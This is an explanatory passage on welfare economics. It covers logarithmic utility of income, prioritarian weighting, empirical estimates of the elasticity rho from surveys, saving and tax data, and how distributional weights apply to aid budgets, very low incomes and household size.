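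Adding up wellbeing on a new scale defined as g(w) gives the same ranking as the priority view, so a critic may suspect that the view is utilitarianism under another name. The Stanford Encyclopedia article argues that a measure of wellbeing has to be plausible in its own right and cannot be chosen to fit the ranking, but this requires a measure that comes before any moral weighting. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, calls the difficulty of saying what the priority applies to the "content problem". Some prioritarians treat the amount of wellbeing as a basic notion, while others use the utility numbers that represent a person's choices among gambles, and she regards these as entirely distinct theories.

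The positions can disagree about a gamble. Suppose one person can have either a sure income of 1,500 dollars or an even chance of 600 or 3,000, and the better option for them is the one with the higher expected wellbeing. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income, the sure income is better for them, because the gamble is equivalent to a sure 1,342 dollars. If wellbeing is income itself, the gamble is better, because it averages 1,800 dollars. In that case, a planner who gives priority to lower incomes by taking the logarithm of the resulting income would still choose the sure 1,500, against the person's own interest and with nobody else affected. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raise an objection of this kind to the priority view.

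Prioritarians can avoid it by applying the logarithm to expected wellbeing instead, but this creates another problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets a wellbeing of 80 and which gets 20. Each expects 50, so this planner prefers the toss to a sure 49 for both. Yet the planner ranks either result of the toss below 49 for both, since 80 × 20 is 1,600 and 49 × 49 is 2,401.

### Multiplying wellbeings that are already logarithms

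A planner may believe that wellbeing is the logarithm of income and that gains in wellbeing matter more for people who have less of it. For such a planner, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* (Adler 2013) weights a dollar to each person by how much wellbeing it adds and how much moral value a unit of wellbeing has at that person's level.

The second factor needs a zero point. Write wellbeing as ln(y/y₀), where y₀ is the income at which it is zero. Adler suggests the point at which a life is only just worth living. If the planner multiplies wellbeings, the score is the sum of ln(ln(y/y₀)), and its slope gives the weight

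1/y × 1/ln(y/y₀)

The first factor weights the poorer person in the opening example over the richer one by a ratio of 5 to 1. With y₀ = 300, wellbeing is 0.69 at an income of 600 and 2.30 at 3,000, so the second factor multiplies the ratio by 3.32, to about 16.6 to 1. With y₀ = 100, the wellbeing levels are 1.79 and 3.40, and the ratio is about 9.5 to 1. A small transfer from the richer person to the poorer one raises the plain sum of log incomes if more than 20 cents of each dollar arrive. With the stacked weight and y₀ = 300, about 6 cents is enough to justify the transfer.

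As with any product of utilities, the result depends on the zero point. Leaving out y₀ and taking ln y in dollars sets the zero point at one dollar and gives a ratio of 6.3 to 1. Using cents gives 5.7 to 1. As y₀ approaches the poorer person's income, the ratio grows without limit, and if income is below y₀, wellbeing is negative and the formula breaks down. This is a problem for aid programmes because the poorest households are the most likely to be near or below any plausible y₀.

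Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson, in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* (2025), calculate how much a logarithmic priority for lifetime wellbeing adds to the weight on a poor person's dollar. They set subsistence at one dollar a day and use an elasticity of 1.5, slightly steeper than the logarithm. In a typical low-income country, a dollar to a working-age person in the poorest fifth gets a utilitarian weight of 3.4, relative to someone on a middle income. Adding the priority raises the weight to 6.9. In a typical high-income country, it raises the weight only from 3.3 to 3.7. Most of the difference comes from incomes, since the poorest fifth in the low-income country live on about 630 dollars a year, not far above the subsistence level of 365, while the poorest fifth in the high-income country have almost 20,000.

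Whether the extra weight is double counting depends on why the planner chose log utility. If the planner chose it because surveys showed that the public wants to favour the poor, the curve already includes that moral concern, and multiplying wellbeings counts it again. If the planner instead inferred the curve from choices people make about their own money, it describes personal preferences. Adding priority is then a second reason to favour the poor, which the planner can accept or reject. Adler separates the two by using one parameter for people's aversion to risk and another for the policymaker's aversion to inequality. He thinks data on people's choices can settle the first, but finds it puzzling how a policymaker could learn their own moral preferences from research.

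A planner might multiply wellbeings only because they distrust comparing units of wellbeing between people, as in Nash's bargaining problem. If they also measure each person's wellbeing as ln(y/y₀), they get the larger ratio, 16.6 to 1, without ever deciding that the poor deserve extra priority. Ferranna and colleagues think the analyst should not choose between utilitarian and prioritarian weights, and they publish both so that policymakers can see how much a result depends on the moral choice.

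### Equal incomes and one disability

In the examples so far, the person with less income has also had less wellbeing. In *Freer than others* (London Review of Books), Bernard Williams discusses Amartya Sen's work and points out that people differ in how well they can turn the same resources into worthwhile activity. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an income of 1,000 dollars and Ana is disabled. A sum of log incomes gives an extra dollar the same value for both.

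Some disabilities may not lower wellbeing at all, and others can lower it in different ways. The table shows the value of one more dollar to Ana, relative to one more dollar to Ben, for three possible effects of Ana's disability. Ben's wellbeing is ln(y/100) in all three cases.

| Effect of Ana's disability | Sum of log incomes | Sum of wellbeings | Product of wellbeings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers her wellbeing by 1 at every income | 1 | 1 | 1.77 |
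| Halves her wellbeing at every income | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Costs her 400 dollars a year in care | 1 | 1.67 | 2.14 |

In the first case Ana is worse off than Ben, but a dollar adds the same amount to either's wellbeing. The utilitarian therefore treats them alike, and only the planner who gives priority to low wellbeing favours Ana.

In the second case a dollar does Ana half as much good, so the utilitarian favours Ben, although he is already better off. The planner who multiplies wellbeings is neutral, because Ana's dollar adds half as much wellbeing but each unit of it counts twice as much. The Nash planner would say that the halving could just as well be a change of units. The prioritarian treats it as a real loss that cancels out only because the strength of priority is ρ = 1. With ρ = 2 applied to wellbeing, Ana's dollar would count twice as much as Ben's.

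The second case is plausible. Ferranna and colleagues assume that healthy people gain more from extra income than unhealthy people, and they cite empirical support. However, their published utilitarian weights depend only on income, so poor health does not lower a person's weight. Their prioritarian weights also depend on lifetime health, and are higher for people who can expect fewer healthy years.

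According to Adler, a utilitarian can justify weights based on income alone only if the people affected are roughly alike in health and other respects, or if those other things add to wellbeing separately from income, as in the first case above. The second condition does not help a prioritarian, because someone with worse health is then worse off at the same income and has a stronger claim to help.

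In the third case, the Nash, utilitarian and priority arguments for a sum of log incomes all support subtracting the cost of care before taking logarithms. Ana has only 600 dollars left to live on after paying for care, so a planner who makes this correction values an extra dollar for her at 1.67 times one for Ben.

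## The case for a logarithmic utility of income

A utilitarian planner can use a sum of log incomes only if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. This idea is almost three centuries old, and economists have since tried to test it against surveys, insurance purchases, savings and tax schedules. Each method yields estimates of the elasticity ρ.

### Bernoulli's argument

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published the argument in Latin in 1738, in a paper about gambling. In the English translation, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), Bernoulli imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal chances. Mathematicians at the time valued a gamble by its average payout, so to them the ticket was worth 10,000 ducats to anyone. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 and a rich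 man would do well to buy it at that price.

His reasoning has four steps:

1. What matters about money is its utility, which depends on the circumstances of the person who gets it.
2. A fortune grows by tiny steps, so a rule for the utility of a tiny gain settles the utility of any gain.
3. The utility of a tiny gain is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to what the person already owns.
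4. The utility of a large gain is the sum of the utilities of the tiny gains that make it up.

If x is a person's wealth, dx a tiny gain and b a constant, then by step 3 the gain in utility is du = b dx/x. Adding up the gains from a starting wealth of a gives the logarithm u = b ln(x/a). The same result follows without calculus. About 70 successive gains of 1 percent double a person's wealth, and by step 3 each adds the same utility, so every doubling adds the same utility.

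Bernoulli used log utility to value gambles. Suppose two players each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair coin toss, so each ends up with 50 or 150. That prospect is worth the same as having the geometric mean, about 87 ducats, for certain. Taking the fair bet is therefore as bad for each player as losing about 13 ducats. For a player who owns 200 ducats, the same bet is only as bad as losing about 6. A Nash planner does the same calculation with different people's incomes in place of one person's possible fortunes.

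### Ducats and half-ducats

The argument depends on step 3, because everything after it is calculus. Bernoulli defends that step by comparing two men. One has a fortune of 100,000 ducats that brings in 5,000 ducats a year, and the other has 100,000 half-ducats that bring in 5,000 half-ducats a year. Bernoulli thinks it clear that a ducat means the same to the richer man as a half-ducat does to the poorer one. A whole ducat is two half-ducats, so it gives the poorer man twice as much utility as it gives the richer man.

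This would be right if the poorer man lived where everything cost half as much, because the two men could then buy the same things. But if they face the same prices, the poorer man is half as rich, and the claim that a half-ducat does him as much good as a ducat does the other restates step 3. The weaker idea that the comparison depends only on the ratio between the two fortunes is compatible with any ρ. At ρ = 2, a ducat is worth four times as much to the man with half the fortune, and at ρ = 0.5 it is worth 1.4 times as much. Only evidence can show that it is worth twice as much, as logarithmic utility (ρ = 1) implies.

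Bernoulli notes exceptions but calls them exceedingly rare. For example, a rich prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom may value a gain of 2,000 more than a poorer man does. Such cases may be less rare among poor households, where a payment might be just enough to buy a cow or a roof when a slightly smaller one would not be. Bernoulli also limits his claim to one person at different levels of wealth, since some people value a ducat more than others who are poorer. A planner who compares different people must also assume that they have the same utility curve.

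Bernoulli's x is wealth rather than income, and it includes food, clothing and the ability to earn. A beggar who makes 10 ducats a year would not give up begging for 50, and if he would accept no less than 100, Bernoulli would say that he owns 100 ducats. If everyone's wealth is ten times their income, the logarithms of wealth and income differ by the same constant for everyone, and the rule for wealth is also a rule for income. That ratio does not hold for a farmer who owns good land but has just lost a harvest, which is one reason to use a household's usual consumption instead of its income in a single year.

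### What people report about their lives

The most direct test is to ask people how satisfied they are and see how their answers change with income. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, did this with six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. A typical question asks people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10. The economists assumed that the ratings measure wellbeing on an evenly spaced scale, apart from random error, and fitted this equation:

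reported happiness = α × (y^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1−ρ) + the effects of sex, age, education, marriage, work, country and year

Here y is household income and α is the strength of its effect. They looked for the value of ρ from 0 to 3 that fitted best. They used only people aged 30 to 55, whose income in one year is a good guide to their long-run income.

| Survey | Place and years | Observations | Best ρ | 95% interval |
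|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | United States, 1972–2004 | 17,603 | 1.20 | 0.91–1.48 |
| World Values Survey | 50 countries, 1981–2003 | 37,288 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.45 |
| European Social Survey | Europe, 2002 and 2004 | 26,687 | 1.34 | 1.12–1.55 |
| European Quality of Life Survey | 28 European countries, 2003 | 8,175 | 1.19 | 0.87–1.52 |
| German Socio-Economic Panel | Germany, 1984–2005 | 78,877 | 1.26 | 0.90–1.63 |
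| British Household Panel Survey | Britain, 1996–2004 | 43,484 | 1.30 | 0.97–1.62 |
| All six | | 212,114 | 1.26 | 1.16–1.37 |

Four of the six intervals include 1, but the combined interval does not. Estimates by sex, age group and level of education all lie between 1.13 and 1.27.

Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, which would link income to happiness even if money had no effect. The German and British surveys interviewed the same people every year, so Layard and his co-authors could compare each person's answers across years. In these comparisons, the link between log income and happiness was about a third weaker but still close to a straight line. They expected some weakening, because errors in recorded income reduce the measured link more when each person is compared only with themselves.

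A bigger limitation for a planner of aid is that they dropped the 5 percent of people whose incomes were furthest above what their age, education and other traits predicted, and the 5 percent furthest below. They suspected that many of these incomes were mistakes or reflected one bad year, and found no clear pattern among them. This group probably included some of the poorest people in the surveys.

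Newer evidence from the United States suggests that ρ is close to 1. In *Experienced well-being rises with income*, Killingsworth (2021) used more than a million reports of how people felt at the moment they were asked. Average happiness rose linearly with log income, as steeply above 80,000 dollars a year as below. This contradicted a 2010 finding by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton that day-to-day happiness stops rising at about 75,000 dollars.

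Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), covers 33,391 employed adults who answered questions on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks. Average happiness still rose in a straight line with log income. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, however, happiness rose with income up to about 100,000 dollars and then barely moved, while among the happiest 30 percent it rose faster above that point. The average follows a straight line partly because these two patterns cancel out.

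Even this may be too complicated. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it, and that their method allowed happiness to jump at 100,000 dollars. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, it did not fit clearly better than a straight line, even for unhappy people.

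These American studies compare different people, so they cannot show that money causes happiness. The link is also weak. The correlation between average happiness and log income is 0.09, and the typical person on $250,000 scores about five points out of 100 higher than the typical person on $15,000. Welfare weights depend only on the shape of the relationship, so its weakness does not affect them.

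### Insurance, saving and taxes

Economists can also infer ρ from what people do, and one of Bernoulli's examples shows how. Caius, a merchant in St Petersburg, has bought goods in Amsterdam that will be worth 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five in every 100 ships sink, so his average loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. With log utility, Caius should insure if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles. With ρ = 2, the threshold is about 15,300. So if a merchant with 10,000 rubles of other wealth buys the insurance, his ρ must be above 1.

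These estimates disagree widely. Layard and his co-authors cite a study of game shows that found contestants hardly minded risk, and a study of insurance purchases that put ρ above 10. A ρ of 30 or more would be needed to explain why shares have paid so much more than safe bonds. In an earlier draft, *The marginal utility of income* (2006), Layard, Mayraz and Nickell attribute the disagreement partly to how people judge a gamble, as a gain or loss from their current position rather than as a change in their total wealth. They think this matters much less for the long-run link between income and wellbeing, because people adapt.

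Economists can estimate ρ from saving decisions, which involve no gamble. If the value of extra spending falls quickly as spending rises (a high ρ), a household wants to spend about the same every year, and a higher interest rate will do little to make it postpone spending. In the standard model, one extra percentage point of interest raises the yearly growth of spending by 1/ρ points, so a response of one point means ρ = 1 and a response of half a point means ρ = 2. The method is fragile because ρ is one divided by the measured response. A response of 0.1 gives a ρ of 10, and a response of −0.1, which could easily be noise, gives −10. The model also assumes that households can borrow freely and that last year's spending does not affect how much they enjoy this year's.

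Other economists estimate ρ from what households buy, usually food. If extra income raises food purchases a lot while a higher price hardly reduces them, ρ is high. For example, suppose food takes 20 percent of the budget, a 1 percent rise in income raises purchases by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in price cuts them by 0.4 percent after households are compensated for the higher cost. Then ρ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.4, or about 1.1. The formula works only if people's enjoyment of food does not depend on what else they have.

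Tax schedules provide estimates if one assumes that legislators want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. Then

ρ = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

If legislators set taxes so that everyone makes an equal sacrifice, a schedule that takes 20 percent of someone's income and 30 percent of their last dollar implies a ρ of 1.6. If everyone paid the same percentage, the two rates would be equal and ρ would be 1, because under log utility an equal percentage loss is an equal sacrifice. But legislators also worry about voters and about discouraging work, and they may choose a progressive tax to give the poor extra priority, whatever they think an extra dollar is worth to people at different incomes.

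### Pooling 158 studies

Acland and Greenberg, who favour utility-weights and oppose equity-weights, combined estimates from these methods in a 2023 meta-analysis. They found 168 studies with American or British estimates and could use 158 of them, which contain 1,711 estimates. Their average gives less weight to studies with noisy estimates, and it does not give a study more weight just for reporting many estimates. The average ρ is 1.61, with a 95 percent interval from 1.18 to 2.05, so on their evidence ρ is above 1. The other intervals in the table follow from the standard errors they report.

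| Group | Estimates | Average ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,711 | 1.61 | 1.18–2.05 |
| Saving over a lifetime | 1,691 | 1.66 | 1.12–2.20 |
| Purchases of food and other goods | 13 | 1.21 | 0.62–1.80 |
| All other methods | 7 | 1.46 | 1.37–1.54 |
| United States | 1,432 | 1.72 | 1.19–2.25 |
| United Kingdom | 267 | 1.34 | 1.14–1.54 |
| Published before 2000 | 1,449 | 1.89 | 1.51–2.27 |
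| Published since 2000 | 262 | 1.11 | 0.74–1.49 |

Acland and Greenberg tested all these differences together and found none statistically significant. They recommend a ρ of 1.6, with checks at 1.2 and 2.0. But the test is weak evidence on whether the methods agree, because all but 20 of the estimates come from saving behaviour. More than half of the saving estimates are statistically insignificant, 14 percent are negative and 26 percent are above 5. An average of such scattered estimates can be precise but wrong if the model behind them is wrong. The studies published since 2000 average only 1.11, and their interval includes 1, the value for logarithmic utility.

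Acland and Greenberg left out one piece of evidence for a lower value of ρ. James Hammitt showed that, in a standard model of how people trade money against the risk of death, ρ cannot exceed the percentage by which people's spending on safety rises when income rises by 1 percent. A separate meta-analysis estimates that percentage at about 0.6. Acland and Greenberg reject Hammitt's result because the model reduces the fear of death to a simple calculation about wealth. The objection is reasonable, but the saving model also leaves out a lot of psychology.

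### Why economists like ρ = 1

Economists often use the logarithm even when their best estimate of ρ is a little higher, partly because it is convenient. For any ρ, measuring incomes in cents instead of dollars leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and at ρ = 1 it also leaves the gain from each policy unchanged. The gift of 100 dollars to a household on 500 dollars adds 0.182 in either unit.

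This protects a planner who compares programmes in different countries. Suppose a statistician converts a poor country's currency wrongly, and the household's income is really 750 dollars and the gift 150. Under log utility, the gain is still 0.182. At ρ = 2, the true gain is a third smaller than the planner thinks, which could lead them to choose the wrong country. Layard and his co-authors had this problem with the World Values Survey, whose records of income units were incomplete. With log income, a wrong unit only shifts a country's average, which their equation already adjusts for. For other values of ρ, they had to let the effect of income differ between countries.

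Officials can also easily understand and dispute the rule that equal percentage gains count equally, whereas few people have an opinion about an exponent of 1.26. But a computer can handle 1.26 as easily as 1, so convenience doesn't justify using 1 if the true value is different.

### Can anyone measure the curve?

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, makes the more basic objection that no objective method exists for comparing differences in wellbeing, between two people or within one person's life. Choices reveal which of two options someone prefers, but not by how much. If the numbers u fit a person's choices, so does f(u) for any increasing function f, and the extra utility from a dollar depends on f. Estimating ρ therefore requires an assumption that cannot be tested against the data.

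The survey evidence depends on each point on the scale standing for the same amount of wellbeing. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) explains that answers may level off as income rises because happiness levels off, or only because people become reluctant to give high ratings. It proposes using response times as extra evidence, on the idea that people answer faster when they are far from the border between two answers. Psychologists have found this kind of distortion in other judgements. When people rated the length of noises from 1 to 7, their ratings leveled off for longer noises, but when the scale had no upper limit, they were roughly proportional to the true length.

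Layard and his co-authors used the German survey to test whether people squeeze the top of the happiness scale. Their predictions of happiness were less accurate for unhappy people than for happy ones, which could be a sign of squeezing. When they stretched the scale until the errors were the same size everywhere, ρ fell only from 1.26 to 1.24. This adjustment relies on the untested assumption that true wellbeing varies equally at all levels.

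The correction is small because income has a small effect on the ratings. In the six surveys, a one-unit rise in log income goes with a rise of between 0.35 and 0.81 points out of 10. Suppose the effect is half a point and exactly logarithmic, and suppose each point on the scale is really worth k times as much wellbeing as the point below it. Then the true value is

ρ = 1 − 0.5 × ln k

ρ is 0.65 if each point on the scale is worth twice the one below it, and 1.35 if each is worth half the one below it. For a dollar to do everyone the same good (ρ = 0), each point would have to be worth more than seven times the one below it. The step from 9 to 10 would then be worth about 3,000 times the step from 5 to 6, which is hard to believe. Someone can therefore distrust the scale considerably and still conclude that ρ is not far from 1.

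*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) finds that the size of the effect is similarly stable. In nine studies, a one-unit rise in log income goes with a rise in wellbeing of 0.16 standard deviations on average, and stretching or squeezing the wellbeing scale moves this average only between 0.11 and 0.17. This range leaves out regressions in which such a change could reverse the sign of the effect. The analysis also assumes a logarithmic relationship, so it doesn't test the shape of the relationship.

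Hammitt's argument about risk is harder to answer. Suppose someone's choices among gambles fit the curve −1/y, which has ρ = 2. This person would accept a sure 1,000 dollars in place of an even chance of 600 or 3,000. A dollar may really lose value that fast for them, or their wellbeing may be ln y and they may also be cautious about wellbeing itself. Both descriptions predict the same choices in every gamble, so betting data cannot separate them. Data on saving have the same problem, since a household may spread its spending evenly over time just because it likes a steady life.

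Matthew Adler and John Broome avoid this by assuming that a person's preferences among gambles maximize their expected wellbeing, which rules out any separate caution about wellbeing itself. Hammitt calls this the Bernoulli axiom. It makes the risk data informative, but it is a claim about what wellbeing means, so someone can reject it without making a factual mistake. Without it, there is little reason to expect different kinds of choice to share one ρ. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* asked people hypothetical questions about risk, saving, altruism and how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one. The median answers implied values of ρ between 0.6 and 13.2, depending on the question.

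People's utility curves can also differ. If Ana's curve bends more sharply than Ben's, the two cannot match at every income, so the planner must choose the incomes at which Ana and Ben are equally well off. The same data support two ways of choosing. One gives them the same wellbeing at a low and a high reference income, which makes Ana better off than Ben at every income in between. The other makes their curves touch at the poverty line, which makes Ana worse off than Ben at every other income.

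Hammitt concludes that planners must choose weights by judgement, which survey evidence and expert opinion can inform. Weighting every dollar equally is also a judgement, since it sets ρ at zero. He also cites Itai Sher's result that weights not derived from a single, broadly utilitarian social welfare function can lead to circular rankings, with one policy above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Weights from a sum of logarithms avoid this. Hammitt therefore shows that evidence cannot settle the value of ρ for someone who rejects the assumptions behind it, but that some values are much harder to defend than others.

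### No upper or lower limit

The logarithm (ρ = 1) is the only curve in the family that puts no upper or lower limit on utility. If ρ is below 1, utility starts at zero and rises without limit as income grows. If ρ is above 1, utility falls without limit as income approaches zero but never rises above zero.

Because log utility has no upper limit, a large enough gain for a rich person can make up for any loss short of someone's entire income. A planner would count one person's fall from 1,000 dollars to 10 as fully offset by another's rise from 1 million to 100 million. Many people would reject that trade, and a planner can do so by giving priority to low wellbeing or choosing a higher ρ. The happiness data give little reason to think that money stops helping above some income. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared about 33,000 Americans with two samples of wealthy people and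 found that happiness kept rising with income.

The lack of a lower limit is a more serious problem for aid. As someone's income approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so a single household with a recorded income of zero can outweigh everyone else. Bernoulli answered that everyone has some wealth, as he broadly defined it, unless they are starving to death. A recorded zero usually means that the survey missed some income, such as home-grown food or help from relatives. A higher ρ makes the problem worse, because utility then falls faster near zero.

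### A range for ρ

If one accepts the assumptions behind the estimates, values of ρ between about 1 and 2 are the easiest to defend. Life satisfaction surveys give estimates between 1 and 1.3, and the meta-analysis, which mostly reflects saving, gives about 1.6. Estimates from choices under risk vary too widely to narrow the range, and spending on safety suggests a value below 1. The logarithm (ρ = 1) is therefore at the low end of the range, so a planner who uses it is more likely to give the poor too little weight than too much. In the earlier example of two people on 600 and 3,000 dollars a year, an extra dollar is worth 5 times as much to the poorer person at ρ = 1, 7.6 times at 1.26, 13 times at 1.61 and 25 times at 2.

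Most of these estimates come from the United States and Europe. A planner who applies them to families living on $500 a year assumes that the curve keeps its shape at incomes few of the studies covered.

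## What aid is worth at different incomes

Under log utility, one extra dollar is worth 1/y to someone whose income is y. Aid programmes pay more than a dollar, and adding up the weights on all the dollars in a transfer of size t gives

ln(y + t) − ln y = ln(1 + t/y)

The table applies this to a payment of 1,000 dollars.

| Yearly income | Weight on the first dollar | Value of 1,000 dollars, ln(1 + t/y) | The poorest person's dollar is worth | The poorest person's 1,000 dollars are worth |
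|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.693 | the same | the same |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 0.095 | 10 times as much | 7 times as much |
| 100,000 | 1/100,000 | 0.010 | 100 times as much | 70 times as much |

The payment doubles the poorest person's income, so its last dollar counts half as much as its first. Valuing every dollar like the first would overstate the payment's total value by 44 percent. For a payment equal to a tenth of someone's income, the same method would overstate the value by only 5 percent.

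For the same reason, a budget does more good when it is split among more people who are equally poor. If ten people on 1,000 dollars get 100 each, they gain 0.953 in total, against 0.693 if one of them gets all 1,000. Delivery costs limit how widely a budget should be split. If it costs 50 dollars to find and pay each person, a budget of 1,000 dollars does the most good as three payments of 283 (a total gain of 0.748), compared with one payment of 950 (0.668) or ten of 50 (0.488).

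### The best way to split a budget

Suppose Ana and Ben both live on very little, and after aid Ana has 30 dollars and Ben has 20. Taking back one of Ana's aid dollars costs about 1/30, and giving it to Ben adds about 1/20. The same trade improves any plan in which someone who received aid ends up with more than somebody else. In the best plan, therefore, everyone who gets aid ends up at a common income L, and everyone else already had at least L. Person i receives

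payment = L − yᵢ if yᵢ is below L, and nothing otherwise

and the planner raises L until the payments use up the budget.

In Grosh and colleagues' example, the government has 30 dollars to give, and the four poorest of the ten people have 6, 8, 11 and 15 dollars. Raising the poorest to 8 costs 2 dollars, raising the two poorest to 11 costs another 6, and raising the three poorest to 15 costs another 12. The remaining 10 dollars raise all four to 17.50, so the payments are 11.50, 9.50, 6.50 and 2.50. The sum of the logarithms of income rises by 2.47. Giving 15 dollars each to the two poorest raises it by 2.31, or 93 percent as much. This simpler plan gives those two too much, leaving them with 21 and 23 dollars while the third poorest still has 11.

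The common level also determines the value of a larger budget. One more dollar for this programme adds 1/17.5 to total utility, as much as a dollar given to someone who lives on $17.50. A donor choosing between two programmes that both pay cash this way should therefore compare the incomes recipients end up with, because their starting incomes determine only the value of the first dollars.

Under this plan, anyone below L who earns an extra dollar loses a dollar of aid, which is a 100 percent tax on those extra earnings. The arithmetic doesn't account for this drawback. Even a planner who could see every income would want to withdraw aid more slowly.

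### When the poor have no priority

Under log utility, a fixed sum of money is worth more to a poorer person. Some programmes raise incomes by something closer to a fixed percentage, as a year of schooling may do. A 10 percent gain is worth ln 1.1, or about 0.095, at every income, whether it adds 100 dollars to an income of 1,000 dollars or 10,000 dollars to an income of 100,000 dollars.

This is true only at ρ = 1. For any other ρ the gain is

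y^(1−ρ) × (1.1^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1−ρ)

and only the first factor depends on income. If ρ is above 1, that factor falls as income rises, so the programme is worth more to the poor. At ρ = 2 it is worth ten times as much to someone on 1,000 dollars as to someone on 10,000. If ρ is below 1, the factor rises with income. At ρ = 0.5 the programme is worth about three times as much to the richer person.

Raising ρ from 1 to slightly above 1 can therefore reverse a decision. Suppose a training course costs the same for every trainee and would raise earnings by 10 percent for people on 1,000 dollars and by 15 percent for people on 10,000. A log planner would train the richer group, because their log income would rise by 0.140 and the poorer group's by 0.095. A planner with any ρ above about 1.16 would train the poorer group first, and most of the survey estimates of ρ are higher than that. If the course's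 cost were proportional to the dollars it added, the log planner would also train the poorer group first.

### Incomes near zero

Because log utility has no lower limit, very low recorded incomes get enormous weights. Someone recorded as living on 10 dollars a year has 100 times the weight of someone on 1,000, and someone recorded at one dollar has 1,000 times. The differences are smaller for larger payments, but a payment of 100 dollars is still worth 25 times as much at an income of 10 dollars as at 1,000, and 48 times as much at an income of one dollar.

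Hahn and Muller (2023), in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, call this a "dictator paradox" because a few people with tiny incomes can determine the result for everyone. They tested it on a US Environmental Protection Agency proposal to tighten the limit on fine particles in the air from 12 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. With conventional weights and household-level income data, 66 percent of the estimated net benefits went to the poorest 0.01 percent of households. Grouping households by income before weighting them changed the size of the net benefit and, in some versions, its sign.

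Analysts usually respond by adding a constant to every income or by counting incomes below some minimum as equal to that minimum. The table shows how adding a constant changes the priority of someone on 10 dollars over someone on 1,000.

| Added to both incomes | Priority for one dollar | Priority for a payment of 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 50 | 17.5 to 1 | 10.8 to 1 |
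| 200 | 5.7 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 500 | 2.9 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

Raising ρ from 1 to 1.3, at the high end of the survey estimates, would increase the priority for one dollar from 100 to about 400. Adding the 200-dollar floor instead cuts it to less than 6. For the poorest households, the floor can therefore matter more than the elasticity, which economists have spent decades estimating, yet analysts often choose the floor with much less argument.

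A minimum, unlike an added constant, gives everyone below it the same weight. With a minimum of 200 dollars, a planner has no reason to prefer someone on 10 dollars to someone on 190. If 200 dollars is added to both incomes instead, the poorer person still has 1.9 times the weight. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency chose a minimum in 2024. According to Hahn and Muller, its guidance treats every household below the 5th percentile of income as if it were at the 5th percentile. They accept that this stops the poorest households from dominating the result, but worry about what it means for how agencies value those households' welfare.

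Daniel Acland, who also worked on the meta-analysis of ρ, prefers to cap the weights. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland 2025) allows no weight above 5 or below 0.2, with a weight of 1 at the median income. The caps apply to incomes below about 14,000 dollars a year and above about 140,000, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. About 85 percent of American households fall between these thresholds. Acland says the thresholds are arbitrary and thinks it matters more that analysts agree on them. The caps are reasonable for American regulations, but they would not distinguish between recipients of foreign aid, because almost all of them have incomes below the lower threshold and would get the same weight.

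A better way to choose an added constant is to estimate the home-grown food and help from relatives that surveys miss. The planner can then check with a more careful survey whether 200 dollars is about right. The rule does not have to change, because the planner is only correcting the income.

### Whose income, and over how long

One year's income can be a poor guide to what a household lives on. If a farmer loses a harvest and earns only 200 dollars that year, but consumes 1,000 dollars' worth by drawing on savings, a weight based on income is five times too high. Surveys in poor countries therefore often measure consumption, which also counts food the family grew and ate.

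Consumption also determines what a payment is worth. If someone who consumes 1,000 dollars a year spends a gift of 1,000 dollars within a year, they gain 0.693. If they spread it evenly over ten years, they gain 0.095 each year and 0.953 in total, ignoring interest and any preference for having money sooner. The calculation is the same as in the earlier example of ten people who share a budget, with years in place of people.

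Taxes and benefits matter for the same reason. Acland points out that income data usually show what households receive before taxes and government support. Suppose one household earns 5,000 dollars and gets 10,000 in benefits, and another earns 60,000 and pays 10,000 in tax. Under log utility, an extra dollar is worth 12 times as much to the poorer household if we compare earnings, but only 3.3 times as much if we compare income after taxes and benefits. Acland thinks a bias this large in favour of the poor undermines the case for weighting at all.

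Household size matters because a family's income has to support everyone in it. Statisticians usually adjust for this by dividing household income by a number that grows more slowly than the number of members, since four people can share one kitchen. They disagree about the right divisor. Under log utility the planner can ignore the disagreement when valuing a transfer. If a household has n members, total income Y and any divisor s, and its members share equally, a transfer of t raises each member's log income by

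ln((Y + t)/s) − ln(Y/s) = ln(1 + t/Y)

so the whole household gains n × ln(1 + t/Y). A payment of 1,000 dollars to a household on 4,000 is worth 0.223 if one person lives there and 1.116 if five do. For any other ρ the divisor does not cancel out.

The planner has to count people rather than households. Suppose an analyst divides a four-person household's income by 2, a common choice, and gives the household a single weight based on the result. An extra dollar for the household then counts twice as much as one for a person living alone on the same total income. Adding up the gains of all four members makes it count four times as much.

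### The weights that governments and charities use

Official guidance in Britain includes weights of this kind. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual for judging public spending in the UK, sets the weight for a group of people at

(median income of the country / median income of the group)^1.3

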